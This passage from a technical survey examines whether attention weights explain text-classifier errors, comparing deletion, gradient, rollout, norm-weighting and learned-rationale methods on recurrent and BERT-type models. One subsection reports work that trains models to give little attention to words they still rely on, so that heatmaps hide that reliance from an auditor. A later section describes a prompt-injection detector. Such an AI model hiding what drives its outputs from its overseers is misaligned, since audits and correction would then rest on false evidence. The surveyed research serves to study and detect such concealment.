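Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the use of replaced weights. They argue that a classifier learns its attention component together with its other layers, so replacing the weights separately for each text doesn't produce a rival explanation of what the model does. Replacement weights are also too easy to find, because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and therefore 179 weights to adjust, while a two-label classifier reduces them all to one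 number. Finding a second set that gives the same number proves only that the first set is not the only possible explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention. They trained the same LSTM with every attention weight fixed at the same value and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one figure from 0 to 1. On the two news datasets the score hardly changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 for world and business news and from 0.942 to 0.934 for hockey and baseball. They set both datasets aside, arguing that attention can't explain a classifier that doesn't need it. The hockey and baseball dataset also has the lowest correlations in the table above.

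This baseline takes little compute, so it makes sense to run it before studying any heatmap from a network of this kind. A small difference between the two networks suggests that the original's predictions may not depend on its attention weights, but doesn't prove it, because training with fixed weights produces a different network.

Next they trained eight copies of each classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. On SST, the copies gave similar weights to the same words. On hospital notes from patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between copies, which makes the divergent weights Jain and Wallace found there look less remarkable. This variation is also a problem for error analysis, because if a second training run would have darkened different words, the heatmap from a single run is poor evidence of a fault in the training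 data.

Their next test supplied the LSTM's learned attention weights to a much simpler classifier, which processes each word without access to its neighbours and then uses the supplied weights to combine the results. If the LSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help this classifier.

| Classifier and weights (F1) | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
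| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple classifier on all four datasets, and helped it more than the weights it learned on its own. So the LSTM had learned during training to put more weight on words that are useful for the task.

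The last row uses weights from an adversary, a complete network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original's outputs while attending to different words. For each training text its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the outputs of the adversary, $a$, and the original, $b$. The second rewards the adversary for attention weights that diverge from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Because one network is used for all texts, its attention weights can't be optimized separately for each text.

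Such adversaries exist. On IMDb, one matched the original's F1 (0.906) with an average JSD of 0.405. With a larger $\lambda$, the JSD on IMDb reached 0.691, almost its maximum, and F1 was still 0.888. But on diabetes, F1 fell to about 0.64 when the JSD approached its maximum. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace greatly exaggerated how easy it is to manipulate attention, but they confirm the basic finding and say it should make anyone looking for the one faithful interpretation of a model cautious. When used to guide the simple classifier, the adversary's weights did far worse than the original's on every dataset except anemia, where they also differed less from the original's.

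The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Learned weights favour words that are useful for a task on average, and a network can reach the same outputs with quite different weights. Neither result identifies the word responsible for a particular misclassification. A word that is useful across thousands of reviews may play no part in a given error, though a generally useful word such as "great" can also cause one. Wiegreffe and Pinter allow that attention may provide a plausible explanation, but plausibility isn't enough to justify retraining the classifier.

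### Removing the most attended items first

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether an attention weight indicates the importance of its hidden state, not whether the hidden state represents its word. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the output layer. They left the rest of the network unchanged, so the procedure avoids the ungrammatical sentences that deleting words creates.

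Serrano and Smith tested 24 classifiers on four datasets: questions sorted into ten topics, film reviews with ten ratings, and product reviews and business reviews with five ratings each. Half the classifiers applied attention directly to the words. The other half first combined words into sentences and then applied attention to the sentences, and Serrano and Smith tested only this last step. The classifiers got 45% to 76% of test labels right, depending on design and dataset, so the tests included many errors, but the results pool them with the correct predictions.

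Removing the item with the highest weight almost always changed the output more than removing a random item did. In the rare exceptions, the two weights tended to be close. This is the best evidence that the item with the highest weight is influential. However, the extra change was often close to zero, even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In the recurrent networks with sentence attention, 84% to 90% of test texts, depending on the dataset, kept their label after either removal, even though each removal took out a whole sentence and the texts usually had ten or fewer.

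A label may survive because several items support it, so Serrano and Smith went on removing items until the label changed. They did this in four different orders:

- at random
- by attention weight, highest first
- by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight
- by that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

With a good ranking, the label should change after few removals. Ranking by attention often required fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradients usually required fewer than attention. In each of the 16 classifiers with a recurrent or convolutional layer before the attention, the texts on which gradients required fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of the 16, gradients required fewer removals on more than half of all texts. Ranking by the product of the two often required slightly fewer removals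 than gradients alone.

Serrano and Smith had to remove many items to change a label, whatever order they removed them in. In several combinations of classifier and ranking, the median text lost nearly all its items before its label changed. In the recurrent networks with word attention, where texts often have hundreds of tokens, many labels stayed the same after they had removed every high-weight word, and changed only after they had removed many words with tiny weights too. They also left out the texts whose label never changed. So when a heatmap of a misclassified text shows three dark words, the wrong label may come from the combined effect of a hundred words with low weights.

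The results depended heavily on how far each network mixes information between words before attention. Labels were hardest to change in networks with a recurrent layer, which mixes the whole text. They changed after far fewer removals with a convolutional layer that mixed each word with only two neighbours on either side, and after the fewest with no mixing layer. Without a mixing layer, attention also ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. In the product-review classifier with word attention and no mixing layer, between 0.5% and 12.4% of texts had to lose more than half their words before the label changed, depending on the order of removal. This fits the high correlations in Jain and Wallace's simpler network. A transformer such as BERT mixes the whole text in every layer, which is a reason for caution about its attention weights, though Serrano and Smith did not test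 one.

Attention did better when only the top item was removed. In 14 of the 24 classifiers, removing the item with the highest attention weight changed the label more often than removing the item with the highest gradient. Gradients did better when more items were removed, because they were better at choosing a set. In all 24 classifiers, removing the item with the highest product of gradient and attention changed the label more often than removing the item with the highest attention weight. When attention is the only score available, it is reasonable to start with the word that has the highest weight, as long as someone checks whether it influenced the label.

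### Networks trained to hide a word

All these classifiers got their attention weights from ordinary training, apart from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries. In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on certain words while still using them to make predictions. A developer could, for example, hide a classifier's reliance on words it shouldn't use, and the heatmap would still look sensible. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) counts Pruthi and colleagues' work among the studies of whether attention gives plausible explanations.

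This may be possible because hidden states mix information from different words. In the Spielberg sentence, a recurrent network could carry information about the director's name into the hidden state for "is" and give that state the weight instead. "Spielberg" would then have a low weight, although replacing it would still change the output.

The experiment shows that a classifier can rely heavily on a word with a low attention weight, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when nobody is trying to hide anything. This result matters most when the person reading the heatmap and the person who trained the classifier have different interests, as in an outside audit. An auditor who deletes or replaces the suspicious words would be much harder to mislead.

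### Words that push against the label

The softmax makes every attention weight positive, so a weight can't show whether its word supported or opposed the chosen label. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier evaluations measured only the size of a word's effect. Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out scores, for instance, treat a rise and a fall in probability alike. A method could do well on such a test while highlighting words that opposed the prediction.

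Their test takes the item $x^*$ with the largest score in a text, removes it, and computes the loss of confidence in the label $\hat{y}$ that the classifier had chosen:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If the item's score is positive, $\Delta C$ should be positive too, since removing a supporting word should make the classifier less confident. A mismatch in sign counts as a violation. For raw attention, this happens whenever removing the most attended word makes the classifier more confident.

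In the Spielberg example, removing "great", the word with the highest weight, makes "positive" less likely, so there is no violation. If "didn't" had the highest weight, there would be one. Someone who trusted the heatmap would then blame "didn't" for the error and might retrain the classifier to rely on it less. That would make the error worse, because "didn't" lowers the probability of the wrong label.

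Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine scoring methods on nine datasets. For text they used LSTMs and convolutional networks with attention, and for questions about images they also used transformers. They averaged over three ways of removing an item to limit the distortion that Hase and colleagues describe. Violations were a problem for most methods, and especially for those whose scores can't be negative, including raw attention. Multiplying attention by its gradient, which restores a sign, removed much of the problem. Four commonly used measures of faithfulness failed to detect the violations.

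The text results don't come from BERT-type classifiers, so the rate of violations in those classifiers may be different. But softmax weights are never negative, so an attention weight can't show whether a word counted for or against the predicted label. This probably matters more for errors than for correct predictions, because a misclassified text often contains good evidence for the correct label, and a classifier may attend to that evidence and still get the label wrong. For any one text, removing the word with the highest attention weight and checking whether the predicted label's score rises or falls shows which way the word counted.

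### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Gradients and deletion have weaknesses too, so when attention disagrees with either of them, we can't tell which is wrong. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided this problem by making classifiers for which they knew in advance which words were responsible for the predictions. In their opening example, which is much like the Spielberg case, they applied four standard attribution methods to the same BERT classifier and a film-review sentence that mentions "eastwood". One method gave that name the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and one gave it a middling score.

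The researchers invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real training texts, and added these copies to the original data. In the simplest shortcut, one token determined the label. Others needed two tokens together, or in a particular order, much as "3 out of 10" in a review reveals the rating only as a sequence. The researchers trained LSTM and BERT classifiers on SST, on IMDb, and on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

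Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, they were at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of a method's top-ranked words that were shortcut words. They counted the top word for one-token shortcuts and the top two words for the others.

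They tested gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients (which average gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one), LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs for many partly masked copies of a text) and random scores. They did not test attention, so their own figures are not evidence for or against attention weights. They do cite earlier work on attention's weak predictive power, and they mention a 2021 experiment by Zhou and colleagues on how faithfully attention picks out words known to correlate with the label.

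The figures still help in judging the scores that others compared with attention. For BERT, the length of the gradient vector at each word had a precision of 0.87 to 1.00 across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Averaging the components of the same gradients gave only 0.34 to 0.46. For the LSTMs, gradient length had a precision of only 0.50 to 0.56 on two-token shortcuts. Multiplying the gradients by the input found every one-token shortcut in the LSTMs, but its precision was 0.35 to 0.92 on their other shortcuts and at most 0.59 for BERT.

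Jain and Wallace's gradient score is the gradient multiplied by the input, except that it drops the sign and they held the attention weights fixed. Multiplying the gradient by the input always found the single planted token in an LSTM. Their score therefore seems reliable for errors caused by a single word in a recurrent network, and attention's weak agreement with it probably counts against attention. The score is unreliable for errors caused by a combination of words.

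Developers can also use this procedure to check attention on their own classifiers. A developer who suspects that names like "Spielberg" act as shortcuts could add an artificial name to positive training examples only, retrain a copy of the classifier, and see whether the heatmap darkens that name in the copy's errors. Failing this test would be stronger evidence against attention than passing it would be in its favor, because Bastings and colleagues found that methods which detect one kind of shortcut can miss another, and real shortcuts are rarely as clean as planted ones.

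### Moving attention in generative models

Most of this evidence comes from recurrent networks. For generative language models, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares attention in failures and successes when a prompt tells a model not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, attention was nearly the same in both. Averaged over heads and layers, the forbidden word received a weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. The forbidden word's greater weight therefore doesn't explain the failures, though someone who looked only at the failures could have taken it for the cause. The same comparison can be made for any classifier that correctly labels some texts similar to the ones it gets wrong.

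Comparisons of this kind show what accompanies an error, but finding out what attention causes requires changing it. Dangal and Shakya did this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), using small generative models that ranged from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a version of LLaMA with 3.2 billion. They studied function tokens, meaning articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers think help a model retain earlier context.

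They first checked whether these tokens matter by replacing them with a neutral token (a newline) and measuring the probability of a later word. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions lowered the probability by 0.088 on average, and it lowered the probability more than replacing the same number of content tokens did at 16 of 21 distances. In the 1.2-billion-parameter LLaMA, replacing prepositions never had the larger effect. Repeated runs gave estimates that differed by up to a factor of two, so these effect sizes are rough.

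Then they increased the attention to function tokens directly, by adding a constant to the scores before the softmax:

$$A'(q,j) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + B(j)\right)[q,j]$$

$A'(q,j)$ is the new weight that token $q$ gives to token $j$, and $B(j)$ is $\delta$ if $j$ is a function token and 0 otherwise. Dangal and Shakya used the same $\delta$ in all layers and heads and tried values up to 2. At a $\delta$ of 2, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in the smaller LLaMA (from 0.0112 to 0.0139).

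The extra attention to function tokens did not improve predictions overall in any of these models. Predictions got neither better nor worse in GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA, and seemed to get worse in the larger LLaMA. In OPT-1.3B, gains at some distances cancelled losses at others. OPT is the most informative case because replacing prepositions clearly harmed its predictions, yet extra attention to function tokens brought no net benefit. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what the model has computed in their hidden states, and that the amount of attention they receive matters little. In the notation for the small classifier, this means that $s_t$ matters more than $\alpha_t$.

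The experiment is limited as evidence about misclassification because it measured the prediction of later words in models not trained to classify. Each LLaMA model also had only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but they report finding no effect on behaviour at distances of 40 to 90. The intervention also raised the weight of every comma and preposition at once, so it does not show whether changing one head's weight on one content word, such as "Spielberg", would change a label.

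## Turning transformer attention into word scores

Most of that evidence comes from recurrent classifiers, which compute one attention weight per word. BERT-base has 144 attention heads, and the basic procedure averages only the [CLS] rows from the 12 heads in the last layer. Researchers have since developed several corrections that use more of the model's internal computation to score each word.

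### Why a transformer has no single attention map

Suppose a BERT-type classifier labels the Spielberg sentence positive, and its last-layer [CLS] row has the highest weight on "great". That row can mislead in several ways:

- The last layer has 12 heads with 12 different rows, and some heads affect the label far more than others. A plain average counts them equally.
- The weight on "great" applies to a vector that has already passed through 11 layers. By then it may hold as much information about "Spielberg" as about "great".
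- Each layer adds the output of attention to the vector that went in, an arrangement called a residual connection. The [CLS] vector could pick up "Spielberg" in layer 5 and keep that information to the end, even if the word's weight in layer 12 is 0.
- Some tokens, such as [SEP], collect a lot of weight but contribute little. Researchers call them attention sinks.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much the choice of layer matters. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict, from the start of a sentence such as "the key to the cabinets", whether the next verb is singular or plural. They then replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between the [CLS] weights and the results of this test was 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third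 and fourth, and only 0.29 in the last, which is the layer the basic procedure uses.

### Weighting by the length of the value vector

A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, so a long vector with a small weight can contribute more than a short one with a large weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of one head for token $i$ as

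$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer. The function $f$ applies the head's value map ($W^V$ and $b^V$) and then the head's part of the matrix that combines the heads ($W^O$). Kobayashi and colleagues score token $j$ by the norm, or length, of its term in the sum, $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\|$, which equals the attention weight times the norm of $f(x_j)$.

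In an invented case with a comma and a word, this reverses the ranking:

| Token | Attention weight | Norm of $f(x)$ | Weight × norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| "Spielberg" | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

A heatmap of attention weights would shade the comma twice as dark as the name, although the name adds almost four times as much to the sum.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the vector norms in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, norms typically lay between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average, so the correction will often leave two content words in the same order unless their weights are close. It matters much more for [SEP], where high weights tend to go with short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

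Rarer words also had larger norms (a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). Norm weighting should therefore move a rare name up the ranking relative to words such as "this" and "of". That makes the heatmap easier to read, but it doesn't show that the name affected the label. These measurements used a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned as a classifier, and fine-tuning may change the norms.

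A norm can't be negative, so the corrected score still doesn't show whether a word supported or opposed the label. It also ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out would both score highly. In the sign test that Liu and colleagues devised, norm-weighted attention and raw attention were the two worst methods. One of their examples is a review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The classifier labelled it negative, but the two methods gave both phrases positive scores.

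### Attention sinks

The weights in each row must sum to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight of 0 when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT's heads use [SEP] as a "no-op" in such cases. In one head, for example, nearly all tokens except nouns attended mostly to [SEP]. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients of the training loss with respect to those weights become very small, so changing the weights slightly would barely change BERT's output. The short [SEP] vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found also support this explanation.

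Anyone who leaves [SEP] out of a heatmap should average the heads before rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. Suppose a head puts 0.95 on [SEP], 0.04 on "of" and 0.01 on "great". In a plain average over heads, this head hardly affects the ranking of the words. Removing [SEP] and rescaling each head first raises "of" to 0.80 in this head, so a head that put almost no weight on words counts as much as any other.

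Generative models also have sinks, usually at the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average by a large factor, and mentions a factor of 1,000. In a text of $n$ tokens, no token can exceed the average by more than a factor of $n$, so that threshold could never identify a sink in BERT, which accepts at most 512 tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) recommends a more practical test, which is to look for tokens that have both a high weight and a low value norm.

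Excluding only the first token may not remove every attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had ordinary norms up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Such late sinks usually occur at uninformative tokens, and some models don't have them. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that a punctuation token can attract large weights and also gather information from the words before it, so excluding every comma could hide a real contribution.

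Even a true sink may affect a model's predictions. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that in five open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, the first token's value vector was short and pointed slightly away from those of the other tokens. *Contribution Weights* (2026) shrank that vector in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the model's next-word predictions got steadily worse as the vector shrank. The paper's explanation is that the sink's vector normally counteracts small amounts of irrelevant information from other tokens. A low weight-times-norm score therefore doesn't prove that a token can be removed safely. A later section covers some newer architectures that avoid sinks by design.

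### Attention rollout

Norm weighting corrects one head at a time and does nothing about mixing between layers. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout addresses the mixing by tracing [CLS] back through all layers to the original words. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $W_l$, then makes room for the residual connection by giving half of the total weight to the token itself:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}, \qquad \tilde{A}_1 = A_1$$

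$I$ is the identity matrix, with 1 for each token's connection to itself and 0 elsewhere. The method treats each entry of $A_l$ as the share of information that passes between two tokens. Multiplying the matrices adds up the shares over every path from [CLS] in the last layer to a word in the input. The scores are the [CLS] row of the last $\tilde{A}$.

The following numbers are invented, for a model with two layers and a text cut down to two words.

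| Row | [CLS] | "Spielberg" | "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 weights of [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1 weights of "Spielberg" | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 weights of "great" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2 weights of [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rollout score for [CLS] | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The basic procedure would give "great" three times the weight of "Spielberg". After the residual correction, the layer 2 row of [CLS] is 0.6 for [CLS], 0.1 for "Spielberg" and 0.3 for "great". "Spielberg" reaches [CLS] by three paths: 0.12 through [CLS] in layer 1, 0.10 through its own vector, and 0.12 through the vector at "great", into which layer 1 mixed much of "Spielberg". These add up to 0.34, slightly more than the score for "great".

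On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the replacement test from 0.29 to 0.71. But the first layer's raw weights already reached 0.69, so most of the gain comes from no longer relying on the last layer's raw weights. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes and computes how much can flow from [CLS] to each word. Its correlation was similar, at 0.70, but the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

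Abnar and Zuidema include one misclassified sentence, "here the NNS differ in that the female", where NNS stands for a plural noun. The verb should agree with "female". Raw attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer, but rollout and flow both gave the plural noun a high score. Replacing that noun with a singular name flipped the model's answer, so the noun is a responsible word by the definition used here. Finding such a word is what someone diagnosing an error would want, but this is only one example. In a sentence the model got right, both methods gave high scores to the subject and to a distracting plural noun, so a high score alone doesn't distinguish helpful words from misleading ones.

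The method did much worse on a sentiment classifier. Abnar and Zuidema applied it to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, the two-label version of the SST film-review sentences. Over 100 test sentences, the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They report no replacement test for this model, so the low correlations may be partly due to the gradients being a poor measure of word importance.

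Some of these failures follow from the rollout formula. It always gives the residual connection half the weight, although a real layer may add a long vector or a short one. Attention sinks keep their scores because the method ignores vector length. In a decoder, the mask lets later tokens attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, so rollout favours the start of the text unless someone corrects for it, as Abnar and Zuidema warn.

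Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout produces the same map for a text whichever label is being explained, a limitation that matters especially for errors. They also object that rollout can't separate supporting contributions from opposing ones, so it adds them together when they should cancel.

### Multiplying attention by its gradient

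Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gives a score with the sign that the weight lacks. In the small recurrent classifier of the previous section, the log-odds were $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, so the gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $s_t$, and the product $\alpha_t s_t$ is exactly what position $t$ contributes. In the Spielberg example, the contributions to "positive" were +0.62 for "great", +0.88 for "Spielberg" and −0.40 for "didn't".

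For one head of a transformer, the same calculation gives

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial \alpha_{i,j}} = g_i \cdot \big(\alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)\big)$$

where $y_t$ is the classifier's score for label $t$ and $g_i$ is the direction in which a change to the head's output would raise that score fastest. The term in brackets is the vector whose length Kobayashi and colleagues measure. The gradient also takes its direction into account, so a long vector at right angles to $g_i$ scores 0, and one pointing the opposite way scores below 0.

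Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine these products over heads and layers:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big((\nabla A \odot A)^+\big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}\,R$$

$A$ holds the weights of one layer and $\nabla A$ their gradients for the chosen label. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with $R$ as the identity matrix, since each token initially contains only itself.
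2. In each head, multiply every weight by its gradient and replace negative products with 0.
3. Average the heads to get $\bar{A}$, and use it to update $R$, going from the first layer to the last.
4. Take the [CLS] row of $R$ as the word scores.

A head that doesn't affect the label has gradients near 0, so it adds little to the average. An attention sink should also add little if the small gradients that Clark and colleagues measured on [SEP] persist after fine-tuning.

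For a misclassified text, it makes sense to compute one map for the wrong label and one for the correct label. With the contributions above, the map for "positive" would show "great" at 0.62, "Spielberg" at 0.88 and "didn't" at 0. The signs reverse in the map for "negative", so "didn't" would have 0.40 and the other two words would have 0. The first map suggests which words to delete or replace, and the second shows that the classifier used some of the evidence for the correct label, but not enough.

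Chefer and colleagues' tests on text support the approach, but less directly than one would like. Their 2020 version also propagates relevance scores backwards through every component of the network. They tested the plausibility of its scores on BERT classifying film reviews, where its top-ranked words matched human rationales better than those of raw attention, rollout and the other methods tested, for every number of words from 10 to 80. They tested the simpler 2021 version on models that answer questions about images, removing words from the question in order of their scores and measuring the fall in accuracy. It did about as well as the 2020 version or better.

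The 2021 paper's best evidence about errors comes from an image classifier. Removing the highest-scoring parts of each image first gave an area under the accuracy curve of 23.99 for raw attention, 20.05 for rollout and 17.32 for the 2021 method, where lower is better. The 2021 method's figure fell to 16.72 when the maps were computed for the correct label instead of the predicted one. The two labels differ only for misclassified images, so the gap of 0.60 must come from those. Accuracy was a little higher after removing the parts that supported the wrong label than after removing those that supported the correct one. This is what we would expect if the maps locate causes of errors, but the effect is small and the paper does not show it for text.

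The sign test of Liu and colleagues, which did use text classifiers, shows a larger gain. On Yelp business reviews, the most highlighted item had the wrong sign in 31% of cases with raw attention and in 2% after multiplying by the gradient. On news topics, the share fell from 28% to 3%. Multiplying by only the gradient's sign gave 16% on Yelp and 18% on news, so the gradient's size matters too. However, these classifiers were recurrent and convolutional networks. Averaged over models and datasets, the violation rate of attention times gradient was 14 percentage points higher in transformers than in the simpler attention models. Part of that gap may come from the task, because the transformers were tested only on questions about images. But violations also increased with the number of layers in the text classifiers, for almost every method.

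A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a weight, but deleting a word is a large change. If either of two words is enough to produce the wrong label, deleting only one has little effect, and the gradients for both may also be small. Dropping negative products before averaging can also give a word a misleading score. Suppose a word's product is +0.5 in one head and −0.5 in another. Its net contribution is 0, but the method averages 0.5 and 0 to get a score of 0.25.

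### Learning the scores from rationales

All these corrections apply a formula that someone chose in advance. *Learning to Explain*, published in January 2026, instead trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict human rationales. For each token $j$, its input $a_j$ holds the 24 weights between that token and [CLS] in BERT's last layer, 12 in each direction. It computes

$$\hat{y}_j = \sigma\big(w_2^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 a_j + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

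ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. With 16 hidden units, the network has only 417 parameters, and BERT itself doesn't change. ExpNet marks a token as important if its score is above 0.5.

George Mihaila used three tasks: SST-2, detecting hate speech in social media posts (HateXplain) and detecting ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). People had marked the rationales for HateXplain. For the other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, marked the training rationales, and two people annotated the test sentences. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third, so its training included no rationales for the task it had to explain. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the human rationales.

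| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (2021 version) | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 on every task, including against nine other methods not shown here. But the comparison on CoLA is weak because every competing method had to mark 15 tokens per sentence. Several of them found all the words that people had marked, but with a precision of only about 0.21. They must have marked most of each sentence, so their F1 is weak evidence of how well they ranked the words. The paper's figures for random marking also contradict each other, so it is hard to tell how far above chance any of these scores are.

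On SST-2, ExpNet found two-thirds of the words that people had marked (recall 0.660), but about seven in ten of the words it highlighted were unmarked (precision 0.285). Gradient-weighted attention highlighted fewer words and had a higher precision, 0.391. On a measure of ranking quality that doesn't depend on a cut-off, ExpNet did best on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks. The extra inputs didn't always help. On HateXplain, a version that used only the weights from each word to [CLS] reached 0.503, compared with 0.473 for the full network.

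ExpNet's training signal is a serious obstacle for error analysis. Mihaila trained and tested it only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, reasoning that attention patterns may be unreliable when the model is wrong. ExpNet can still score the words in a misclassified text, but the evaluation does not show what those scores mean. Because it imitates human rationales, it may well leave out a word such as "Spielberg" that led to the wrong label. The F1 scores measure plausibility, which the paper argues is a sounder basis for evaluation than deletion tests. That may be true of explanations meant to match a reader's judgement, but someone retraining a classifier needs to know which words the classifier used.

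### Scoring heads instead of words

In September 2026, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) took errors as part of their subject, but they scored attention heads instead of words. Their classifier was a DeBERTa model, a 12-layer encoder similar to BERT, trained to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to make a language model disregard its instructions. They ran it on about 30,000 texts, roughly a third of them injections. For a text $x$, the influence of head $h$ in layer $k$ is

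$$S_{k,h}(x) = \Delta_{k,h}(x)\; C_{k,h}(x)\; \alpha_k(x)$$

The first factor, $\Delta_{k,h}$, measures how far the head's output points towards "injection" (positive) or "benign" (negative). It is the dot product of that output with the difference between the two labels' rows in the classification layer. $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output. $\alpha_k$ (not an attention weight here) is the layer's share of what attention adds to the token's vector across all layers. A head with $\Delta = 2$ that supplies half the attention output of a layer with a 20% share scores $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.2$.

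In the first layer, the heads' shares looked similar for correct and incorrect predictions. In the last layer, one head dominated when the classifier correctly accepted benign texts, and another dominated when it correctly detected injections. When the classifier was wrong, the pattern resembled the opposite class's, so a benign text flagged as an injection had a pattern like an injection's. Some resemblance is expected because the classifier gave both the same label.

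The depth at which errors arise is more informative. Through most of the network, the signals for the two labels grew gradually and partly offset each other. In the last layers, the injection signal rose abruptly for benign texts that the classifier wrongly flagged, and the benign signal rose for injections that it missed. One last-layer head had an average score of +0.13 on wrongly flagged texts, compared with +0.03 on correctly detected injections. That head can't simply be called faulty, because it was also among the heads that pushed most strongly towards "benign" on other texts. Some of the errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since language models supplied them.

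Bouger and colleagues then removed six of the model's heads at a time to check whether the scores identify heads that matter. Removing the six with the most influence on correctly detected injections lowered F1 by 0.014, to 0.898. The classifier missed 257 more injections but correctly accepted 50 more benign texts. Removing the six with the most influence on correctly accepted benign texts lowered F1 by 0.009. The classifier made only 9 fewer correct decisions on benign texts but 138 fewer on injections, so these heads were hardly specific to the class used to select them. Removing six heads chosen for benign texts by $\Delta$ alone lowered F1 more, by 0.015. Bouger and colleagues think the effects are small because the heads are redundant, but they did not test removing six random heads for comparison.

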